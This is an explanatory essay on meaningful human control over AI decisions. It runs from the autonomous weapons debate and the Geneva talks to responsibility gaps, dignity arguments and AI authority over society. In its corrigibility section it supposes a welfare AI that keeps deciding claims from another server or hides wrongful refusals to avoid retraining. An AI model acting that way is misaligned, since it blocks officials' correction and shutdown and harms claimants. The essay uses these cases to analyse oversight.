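# Meaningful human control over AI decisions and what it implies for AI development

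## What the requirement says and how it arose in the debate on weapons

Meaningful human control is a principle in the ethics and law of artificial intelligence (AI). It requires people to keep enough control over every consequential decision involving AI so that they can direct what the system does and fairly be held responsible for the result. Campaigners in Britain introduced the phrase in 2013, in the debate about weapons that pick their own targets. Diplomats took it up, philosophers tried to define it, and AI researchers adopted a principle of human control for their own field.

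A decision is consequential if it seriously affects someone's life, liberty, health or livelihood, or the direction of a society. The requirement does not cover other decisions, so a navigation app may choose the route to a restaurant without anyone's approval. Even in a consequential task, people leave most of the small choices to the machine. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several experts about human control. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gave the example of a walking robot, which places each foot without human direction because someone has decided that it may choose its own footing as long as the choice does not conflict with a higher command. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Conn that he would not demand meaningful human control in everything, and that how much control people need depends partly on the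 kind of decision.

Humans must have control, but the operator need not have all of it. In an air strike, the operator shares control with the commander who plans the attack, the engineers who built the weapon, and the analysts who provided information about the target area.

Control also requires more than a person's presence. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum by Article 36, the British group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the situation. This person takes part in the process but controls nothing that matters. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adds other cases in which a person is present but lacks meaningful control. The person may be able to influence one part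 of a process but not the part that matters more morally. They may also have real causal power but lack the psychological capacity to respond well under the circumstances, or have a false idea of what the machine can do.

### Article 36 and the wording of the demand

Article 36 is named after the clause in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013 it challenged a gap in British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor, had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, would be only a small technical step, and called this "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

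The two statements could coexist because nobody had explained what human control meant. Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. The group therefore asked for human control over each attack and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

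These conditions do not require a person to approve the final shot. Some existing artillery shells, such as the German SMArt 155, search an area for objects that match a set profile, for example the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first one they find. The commander cannot intervene after launch. Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match the profile. The commander's control comes from decisions made before launch: where the search area lies, how large it is, how long the shell searches and what counts as a target. The commander can know what else is in the area if it is small and the search is short, but that knowledge becomes less reliable as the area or search time grows.

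Three years later Article 36 (2016) reduced the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses a button when prompted by a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and it must pass a threshold. The word "meaningful" refers to this threshold but doesn't specify where it lies. Critics have called the word vague. The group largely agreed, but replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open and that the phrase was meant to structure a negotiation. That is a fair defence of the choice of word, but with the threshold left open, a government can endorse the phrase while meaning very little by it.

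As the phrase spread, people began to drop the words "over individual attacks", as *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament institute (UNIDIR), observed. Some then spoke of control over weapon systems, others of control over their critical functions. The difference is large, because an off switch might count as control over a weapon system even if the weapon carried out dozens of strikes between one human decision and the next.

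The individual attack matters to Article 36 because the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is built around it. The rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are human beings. They must verify the objective, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and call off the attack if the balance changes. No formula determines when the expected harm is excessive. On this reading, a machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. The group worried that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until a single approval covered many strikes over a wide area and a long period, without anyone having judged each strike individually.

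The argument does not depend on how well machines perform, so improving their sensors would not refute it. But it is not enough to support a ban. Article 36 itself conceded that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit on what an autonomous weapon may do, which is one reason campaigners wanted a treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

Within months, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war" and asked states to suspend development of such systems. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, Britain was the only one of 26 nations to reply that existing law was enough.

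The discussion then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the convention's delegates, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, uses a more neutral definition. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under that definition, the searching artillery shell is an autonomous weapon whether or not people meaningfully control it.

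Delegates did agree that control over these weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", as the convention's group of governmental experts confirmed in its 2023 report. The ICRC quoted this passage in a submission to the UN secretary-general. Delegates still disagreed about whether states should bind themselves to a new rule on such control.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference took up that dispute in Geneva in November 2026 but did not settle it. Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November after a week of talks. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

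The United States wanted less than this. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the US position had hardened over the preceding half-year. The United States favoured something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. Russia, India and Turkey supported that view. At the conference, the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

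Russia delayed proceedings on the first day by objecting to the agenda. Jurist reported that Russia too argued that existing law covers autonomous technologies. Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked the expert group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

On the other side, the European states Austria, Belgium and Ireland had joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the talks, defended the compromise. Its foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks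 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

The sponsors had majority support. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On the opening day, Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cited the coalition's wider tally of 130 countries in favour, which is more than the convention has members. The coalition's director put the opponents at about a dozen, enough to block the sponsors under the convention's consensus rule. The same rule will apply to whatever the experts produce in 2028.

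The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It had already called for binding rules to keep sufficient human control and judgement in the use of force in its May 2021 recommendations, *Autonomous weapons*. The position the ICRC (2026) published in March is more exact. It would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC asks for limits on the type of target and on the duration, scale and area of operation, and for use only where civilians are not present. It also asks for human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Much the same settings gave the commander of the searching shell what control he had.

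The ICRC asked for "meaningful human control" by name in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the middle of the conference week, although it has also said that a treaty could rest on the principle without containing the words. Three days after the talks ended, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the case to the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) headed her statement with the demand that no weapon or technology put hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

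The United States and Russia make the same argument that British ministers made in 2013. It has some force, since no state at the talks denies that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Its weakness, which Article 36 identified, is that the law requires a judgement about each attack but does not specify how much a single attack may include. Until that is settled, two armies could both claim to comply even if one let an armed drone search for targets over a battlefield for an hour and the other let one search over a province for a month.

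### From weapons to AI in general

AI researchers began to extend the idea of meaningful human control beyond weapons. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make sure AI systems "do what we want". The letter drew more than 4,000 signatures, and Article 36 linked the letter to its own demand for human control over each use of a weapon. Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk were among those who signed a second open letter, which called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

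In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for the development of AI. Under the principle entitled "Human Control", humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the delegated decisions should serve objectives that humans have chosen. Because the principle concerns delegation rather than attacks, it covers any decision, but it is also easier to satisfy. Greene told Conn that he found it unclear what a violation would look like, since people build every AI system and have in some sense delegated to it whatever it decides. He read the principle as a demand that people hand over each kind of decision knowingly.

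Even on that reading, open-ended systems cause trouble. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not murder anyone or spend all the company's money, because the employee already knows this. With a flexible machine, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Taken literally, the Asilomar principle would let a person knowingly hand over everything in a single decision, which meaningful human control would not allow.

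Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubted that there was much control left to defend. In his view, people have already given it up in stock trading and in running power grids, where events move too fast and involve too many variables for anyone to follow. He thought people accept this as long as the machine decides as they would have with enough time and data. They want to intervene only when its decisions differ from theirs, and he considered finding those cases an unsolved problem.

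Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were more hopeful. They argued that highly autonomous systems can remain under human control if engineers design them for it. Their theory has two conditions, called tracking and tracing, and they extended it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

### Control, oversight, alignment and corrigibility

Yampolskiy's remark conflates whether a machine decides as people would wish with whether people control it. To distinguish these and two related ideas, suppose a welfare ministry uses an AI system to decide disability benefit claims.

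Human oversight is the practice of monitoring an AI system and stepping in when necessary. For example, caseworkers may read the system's decisions, reverse the bad ones and halt the system if errors accumulate. A caseworker is "in the loop" if they approve each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if they watch the decisions go out and can intervene. Both terms describe a person's role in the process without specifying what the person can achieve in it. A caseworker who has to approve four hundred files by evening is in the loop, but may approve them without judging each case, like a weapons operator who presses the fire button whenever a light comes on.

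When an AI system proposes decisions on benefit claims, meaningful human control requires that the caseworker have the medical file, the grounds for the proposed decision, time to read both, and the authority to overrule it. The ministry must be able to change the entitlement rules and see the decisions change accordingly. An official must also understand the system well enough to answer to a claimant who wrongly lost her income. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly take the blame.

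Alignment is agreement between what an AI system aims at and what people want or ought to want. The benefits system is aligned if it aims to pay everyone who is entitled. It is misaligned if it learned in training to save money by refusing claimants who seldom appeal. An aligned system can still be outside human control, since it might decide every claim correctly while nobody in the ministry could alter or explain any of its decisions. Officials can also control a misaligned system for as long as they are attentive and catch the wrongful refusals.

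Corrigibility is a property of the system itself. A corrigible system accepts correction, modification and shutdown. If the ministry suspends it for an audit, it stops and leaves its records intact. A system that carried on deciding claims from another server, or hid the refusals that might lead the ministry to retrain it, would not be corrigible. Corrigibility is no substitute for control, because officials must also be able to tell when to shut the system down. But if they cannot shut it down, their knowledge and good intentions are of little use.

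All this becomes harder as the system does more. The system described so far issues one decision per claim, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. If told to clear the backlog, an agent might request hospital records, write to employers, book examinations and close files, with no natural point for a caseworker to approve anything.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. It could run the whole office and draft the regulations. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task. Even with unlimited time, officials might be unable to follow the reasons for its rulings. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that she did not know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than themselves, because the traditional methods of verification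 seem to fail.

The demand for meaningful human control began with artillery shells and drones, but it also bears on the most ambitious aims of AI developers. How far it should reach depends on three questions. The first is why people owe one another control over such decisions, even where a machine might decide better. The second is what knowledge, time and power people need for their control to be real. The third is what the requirement would forbid, which could be certain uses of AI, certain designs, or building general and superhuman systems at all.

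## Why a person should answer for a decision

Two arguments support keeping a person responsible for every consequential decision, and they apply to different failures. Suppose the welfare ministry's AI system misreads a claimant's medical file and stops her disability benefit. No official read the file, the engineers who built the system have never heard of her, and putting the system on trial would be pointless. The argument from the responsibility gap holds that letting the machine decide is wrong because no one can answer to her for the decision. The argument from dignity holds that a person should have taken on the burden of deciding against her, even if the system read the file correctly and she was not entitled to the money.

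### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people had a workable way of assigning responsibility for ordinary machines. The operating manual lists what a machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

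A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that records images of the ground it has crossed and how hard each crossing was, then uses this record to steer. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. If the vehicle uses a neural network, the programmer cannot read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If it learns by trial and error while in use, errors are part of how it works, so nobody can promise to remove them.

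In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

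Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. When a machine's decision causes a grave wrong, there must be someone whom others can fairly hold responsible.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control.
3. The makers and users of a sufficiently autonomous machine do not control its decisions.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. Therefore people should not leave decisions that can cause grave wrongs to such machines.

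Sparrow drew this conclusion for weapons, but Matthias thought that society could no longer do without learning machines and that morality and law would have to adapt.

The demand for a responsible person is most plausible when a machine kills. Sparrow regarded it as the least that people owe an enemy, because killing without anyone accepting responsibility treats human beings like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes for which nobody is responsible. Still, people accept some harms without a culprit. Matthias noted that if a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, society accepts the loss. Sparrow allowed for accidents too, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. With that restriction, the demand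 seems right for killing, and probably for imprisonment or the loss of a livelihood. It is much less convincing in another of Matthias's cases, where an executive misses a meeting because a self-adjusting lift strands him.

Few people think a machine can bear responsibility. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argued that none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that moves us as human suffering does. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it into battle in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who choose their own actions and so escape their commanders' control, but understand too little to be responsible for what they do.

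The claim that makers and users lack control is weaker. Sparrow argued that programmers who disclose a weapon's limits pass the risk to the buyer, and that blaming them for what the weapon later learns is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. It seems more plausible to hold the commander responsible. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow replied that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, since the officer's orders influence its choice but don't determine it, though he admitted that the sense in which it "could" choose otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. But this difference doesn't show that the officer is innocent. We would still blame someone who let a vicious dog loose in a playground, even though he didn't determine which child it bit.

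### Is there really a gap?

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denied that responsibility gaps exist. It argued that some harms are nobody's fault and that, where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defined the gap it argued against as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. It then questioned how both conditions could be true of a machine. A drunk person may have no control over what he does at midnight, but he is to blame because he had control when he started drinking at eight. In the same way, a manufacturer may have had no control over a car when it crashed but full control over whether to sell it after so little testing. If everyone took proper care at every earlier stage,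 the crash was an accident for which no blame is fitting.

This reply works well for cars. It is harder to accept for Sparrow's aircraft, because "accident" is an odd word for the deliberate bombing of soldiers who have surrendered. Defenders of the reply can answer that an aircraft with no grasp of moral reasons cannot commit a crime, even if the bombing resembles one, and that the wrong was to arm it. That seems correct, and it moves the problem to before the bombing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the problem a control gap, meaning that the machine has causal control over an outcome but lacks the moral control that such an outcome requires. People who deploy such a machine put others at risk and have a duty to reduce that risk to an acceptable level before anyone is harmed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control,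 and giving the machine its own moral agency. If engineering alone made the risk acceptable, their argument would give no further reason to involve a person in the decision.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejected the gap for the opposite reason. He thinks there is too much responsibility to go round. His case depends on separating blame from answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if others can properly ask her to give her reasons and account for her part in it. Kiener proposed that two conditions are together sufficient for this:

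- she caused the harm or contributed to it, and
- she had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls the result strict moral answerability. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver was careful and deserves no blame, but he may not tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. They have a right to ask, and he must answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. Kiener explains this with an idea of John Gardner's that when someone does not achieve what he had reason to achieve, the same reason still applies and now supports doing the next best thing. For the driver, that includes answering the parents, because silence would add disrespect to the injury.

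In another version of the case, an autonomous car replaces the driver. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car crashes because of both choices, though neither alone would have caused a crash. Carol and Dan each contributed, and each had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole of it. One person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. Testers, regulators and interface designers may also be answerable. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, since victims cannot question everybody, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

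Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the lorry driver owes, but does not claim to have proved that it exists. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the careful driver has no judgement to revise. Kiener seems to be right about the driver, as almost anyone would be appalled by a driver who refused to speak to the parents. But the intuition weakens as a person's contribution to the harm gets smaller. A compliance officer who approved one of a car's subsystems two years before it crashed is hardly in the driver's position, yet on Kiener's account she is also answerable, though perhaps with a less stringent duty to reply.

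A critic may also object that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that the absence of blame is a gap only if blame is needed. Nobody complains of a responsibility gap in the movement of the planets, for example. He argues that once a fair practice of answering is in place, critics must show why anyone also needs blame, unless the answers themselves reveal fault. This argument is persuasive for honest accidents.

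*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends strict answerability to people who deploy AI agents. In its main example, the leader of a research group uses an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person and, over several weeks, declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. The group leader neither foresaw nor controlled any of these actions, so on the older view nobody might be responsible. Baum and colleagues hold that she is answerable regardless of fault, because her role obliges her to protect confidentiality and supervise students, and because she could have taken precautions when she set the agent's rules. The student may demand an explanation. The group leader may justify what happened, offer an excuse, or apologise, and she becomes open to blame only if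 she can neither justify nor excuse it. If the agent broke adequate rules, its provider is answerable, and she and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm. The proposal leaves open who must pay compensation.

This is a sensible way to treat an individual with an assistant, but Baum and colleagues do not extend it to cases where an institution is the deployer or several people share the oversight. That excludes the welfare ministry and most other bodies that make consequential decisions in large numbers, where it is also easiest to lose track of who is responsible.

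Strict answerability defeats the argument that machine decisions necessarily leave nobody responsible, but it leaves one part of Sparrow's demand unmet. He thought the relatives should learn the reasons for the death, but developers and deployers can only give reasons for what they did. The claimant who lost her benefit would learn that the system had passed its tests, that the ministry had good grounds for using it, and that everyone regrets the mistake, but nobody could give her their reasons for rejecting her claim, because no person had considered it.

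### Bearing the moral weight

The argument from dignity addresses that missing consideration. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that something is lost when AI makes high-stakes decisions, even if it always reaches the verdict that human experts would have reached. She focuses less on weapons and cars than on relationships that already carry duties, namely those a judge owes a defendant, a doctor owes a patient, and citizens owe one another. Her argument has four steps.

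1. A person who makes a life-altering decision about someone in such a relationship must treat them as a moral equal.
2. This requires a moral agent to take on the decision as their own, aware of what it will mean for that particular person's life.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. Therefore leaving the decision to an AI system denies the person a form of respect, even if the decision is correct.

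The respect in the first step is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve as human moral agents, whatever their merits. Few people would deny that judges and doctors owe people this respect.

The argument depends on its second step. Susienka points out that people who make grave decisions usually feel burdened by them even when they decide correctly, and that we would worry about a judge who felt nothing when sending someone to prison for life. Someone who merely reports a machine's output has no such burden. She adds that an AI system judges people by statistics about others. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, not a report on people who resemble her in a few respects.

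Susienka's statistical argument is the weaker of the two. Probabilities do tell us something about individual cases, contrary to her claim, which is why patients have reason to care about survival rates. Doctors and judges also generalise from earlier cases, and a system that reads a defendant's entire file may take more of his circumstances into account than a judge who has ten minutes. Her point about the burden is better, but it describes only good judges. A bored or prejudiced judge gives the defendant no recognition either, so having a human decide makes this kind of respect possible but does not guarantee it.

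Susienka bases the third step on the view that AI lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. This will not satisfy readers who expect machines to acquire some of these. But she also argues that even a machine that could feel the seriousness of sentencing someone would not have the relationship with a defendant that gives a judge her duties, and that it would still be doubtful whether people may hand those duties over.

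The argument also concerns the people who delegate decisions. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka holds that citizens keep their sense of responsibility for their society only by exercising it. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the man in front of her has an occasion to ask whether the law is right. If a machine applies the law, the sentence may be the same, but fewer people have to face that question.

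### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones. She cites John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right. Tasioulas's 2022 essay *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* supports her view, since it holds that the procedure behind a decision matters as well as the outcome. But Huq, a legal scholar, is closer to an opponent. His 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision* examined several justifications and found that none supports a general right. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually serve people better.

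Huq's alternative leads to the main objection, which is that a right to a human decision harms people if a machine makes fewer mistakes than humans do. Suppose a hospital examines 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a cancer. Its radiologists miss twelve of these cancers, and an AI system would miss seven. If the hospital insists that a radiologist decide, then on balance five more people a year go home with an untreated tumour. A few years later, the hospital could compare its records with the system's readings and identify the patients whose cancer the machine would have caught. It would have to tell them, or their families, that it had accepted this risk out of respect for their dignity. Most of them would surely have chosen the more accurate reading if anyone had asked, and it is hard to see how overruling people's wishes about their own bodies respects them.

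The figures are invented, but the situation is plausible. Kiener wrote in 2024 that AI already outperformed humans in fields such as medical diagnosis. In poor regions, the alternative to AI may be no expert at all, rather than a slightly less accurate doctor. Matthias described a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms as a result. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because a clinic with an expert would not need the machine. A strict right to a human diagnosis would leave patients there with no diagnosis.

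Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and asks only that people acknowledge what they are giving up. She also warns that each such choice weakens the incentive to train human experts. This is a good reason for a health service to keep training pathologists, but it does not justify giving today's patients a worse reading.

The dignity argument looks weak for scans but holds up much better in sentencing. A distinction in Kozlovski's *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) helps explain why. Some questions have a measurable answer, while others involve values that no common scale can rank. Building on the philosopher Ruth Chang, Kozlovski gives the example of choosing between careers in accounting and music. Neither seems better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because an extra $500 a year for accounting wouldn't settle the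 matter. In such cases, he argues, there is no right answer to discover, and the person has to commit herself to one of the options. A machine could pick for her, but she would have given up the power to decide what kind of life she leads. Societies also face such choices, for example whether to give scarce medical treatment to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

A biopsy or the passage of time will show who read a scan correctly, but nothing that happens later will show that a burglar should have received three years instead of four. The right sentence depends on how much weight punishment, deterrence, mercy and the safety of others deserve in his case. Anyone who claims that a machine makes fewer sentencing errors must therefore first decide what counts as an error. If the standard is agreement with past judges, the machine would reproduce their faults. Accuracy in predicting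 new offences covers only one of the things that matter, and even that accuracy is contested. Susienka reports that COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute depends largely on which definition of fairness one uses.

A criminal sentence is also something a community does to one of its members and has to justify to him in person. The judge who explains it speaks for that community. A radiologist reading a scan has no comparable role and may never meet the patient. The patient needs recognition later, when a doctor discusses the result with her.

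The objection from accuracy still has some force in court. If judges regularly give black burglars longer terms than white burglars with the same record, something is wrong, even if we don't know the right sentence for burglary. If a machine would treat them alike, everyone's right to a human judge would keep some defendants in prison for extra months. Susienka would allow a defendant from a group with a history of such treatment to choose the machine. That response seems correct, and it means the right to a human judge belongs to the person affected, who may waive it. Officials could not invoke it against that person to protect their own role.

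Medicine and law both involve questions of fact and questions of judgment. Courts have to settle facts, such as whether a fingerprint matches. Doctors and insurers face questions that can't be answered with a scan, such as whether to begin a gruelling treatment with a small chance of success, or whether to refuse to pay for one.

### A human decision or a human owner

A person can answer for a decision without having made it, as the group leader does for her agent's messages that she never saw. The responsibility argument, to the extent that it survives its critics, requires only that someone be answerable in this way. Sparrow considered having an operator approve every use of lethal force. He thought this would avoid the problem only until faster combat and vulnerable radio links led armies to drop the practice. Even while it lasts, approval may achieve little. A fighter pilot who sees icons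 that an AI has marked as friend or foe makes the final decision to fire, but relies on the AI's earlier decision about who is an enemy. Requiring a human decision each time therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone is fairly responsible.

Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that supervisors of automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for something they only partly control. To avoid this, an owner needs the power to refuse the system, limit its use and withdraw it, and an adequate understanding of how it works, which the tracing condition also requires. Naming the owner in advance also helps. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. He later suggested that such a declaration need not create new responsibility,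 because the person who makes it is already one of many who are answerable. She gives others permission to come to her first, so that victims know whom to ask and nobody is singled out unfairly.

Where the dignity argument is strong, having an owner who answers for the AI's decisions does not satisfy it. An official who takes responsibility for ten thousand sentences in advance has considered none of the people who will serve them, and each defendant needs someone to decide his case. AI can still have a role in that decision under Susienka's own premise, which is that a person must take up the judgement and endorse it as her own. A judge can do this with a recommendation she has read. Susienka doubts that a signature would be enough, since people under pressure to be efficient will seldom override the machine. How far reviewers resist that pressure is an empirical question. At a minimum,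 the judge would need to be free to depart from the recommendation without penalty, and she would need to give the defendant reasons that she herself accepts.

For the scan, it is enough that the hospital answers for its choice of system and the system's mistakes, and that a doctor decides with the patient what to do about the result. The welfare ministry could apply the same principle by letting the system grant clear claims on its own, with a named official answerable for the errors, because a claimant who receives the money she asked for has not been denied recognition. Refusals would go to a caseworker, who would have to consider the claim and tell the claimant why she will not be paid.

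## Why authority over a society should stay with people

A caseworker can tell a claimant why the ministry refused her benefit, but the legislature decided who is entitled to one. The claimant can vote against its members and campaign for a different law. An AI system could take over the legislature's job as well, setting the entitlement rules and the taxes that pay for benefits, and it might do this better than the present politicians. This would give it power over everyone, whereas the argument from dignity was about how an official treats one person.

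*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) explains that one agent has power over another if it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. The first agent may affect how well the other's life goes, change their options, or influence their beliefs and desires. An AI system is often just a tool that officials or companies use to exercise such power. But Lazar thinks a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise, and is under nobody's effective control.

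### Knowing better does not make anyone boss

Even if a machine's policies really would be the best ones, it would not follow that the machine should govern. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He was debating the economist Bryan Caplan about whether people who understand economics should have more say in politics. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If knowing best gave a right to rule, Catholics would have that right provided that Catholicism was true, and a powerful enough church would need to convince only itself. Estlund thought the argument was no better for economists, and the same objection applies to machines.

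Estlund proposes that a claim to rule, even one based on greater knowledge, must be acceptable from a wide range of viewpoints that are neither crazy nor vicious, even if many of them are mistaken. He adapted this from John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rawls also held that people in power must justify what they do with reasons that citizens can follow, which he called public reason.

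Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* applies this standard to John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people govern wisely. But educated people may share other traits that cancel the benefit, for example if they were also more racist than everyone else. A citizen who suspects this may be wrong, but her suspicion is reasonable, and that is enough to defeat the claim to extra votes. The same suspicion is reasonable about an AI system, which may have more knowledge of economics than anyone and still have a bias from training that nobody has thought to test for.

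Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and do so without knowing better. Estlund agreed that they do, and said in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. The philosopher Mulligan goes further, arguing that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy along with every other plausible form of government. He is probably right if a single reasonable objection counts as a veto. Still, a democracy, unlike a government of experts, does not rank the people it overrules below anybody and gives them a chance to win next time.

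An AI government could not make up for this by giving an excellent justification for every tax demand. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out that justifying a decision shows only that the decision itself was permissible, not whether the procedure was proper or whether whoever decided had the authority to do so.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a similar conclusion from an account of freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when the person affected cannot control or contest it. Pettit defines freedom this way because he thinks the common view, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, overlooks the slave of an easygoing master. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how the slave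 adjusts his behaviour to suit the master because he expects trouble if he doesn't, so the master controls him without ever interfering.

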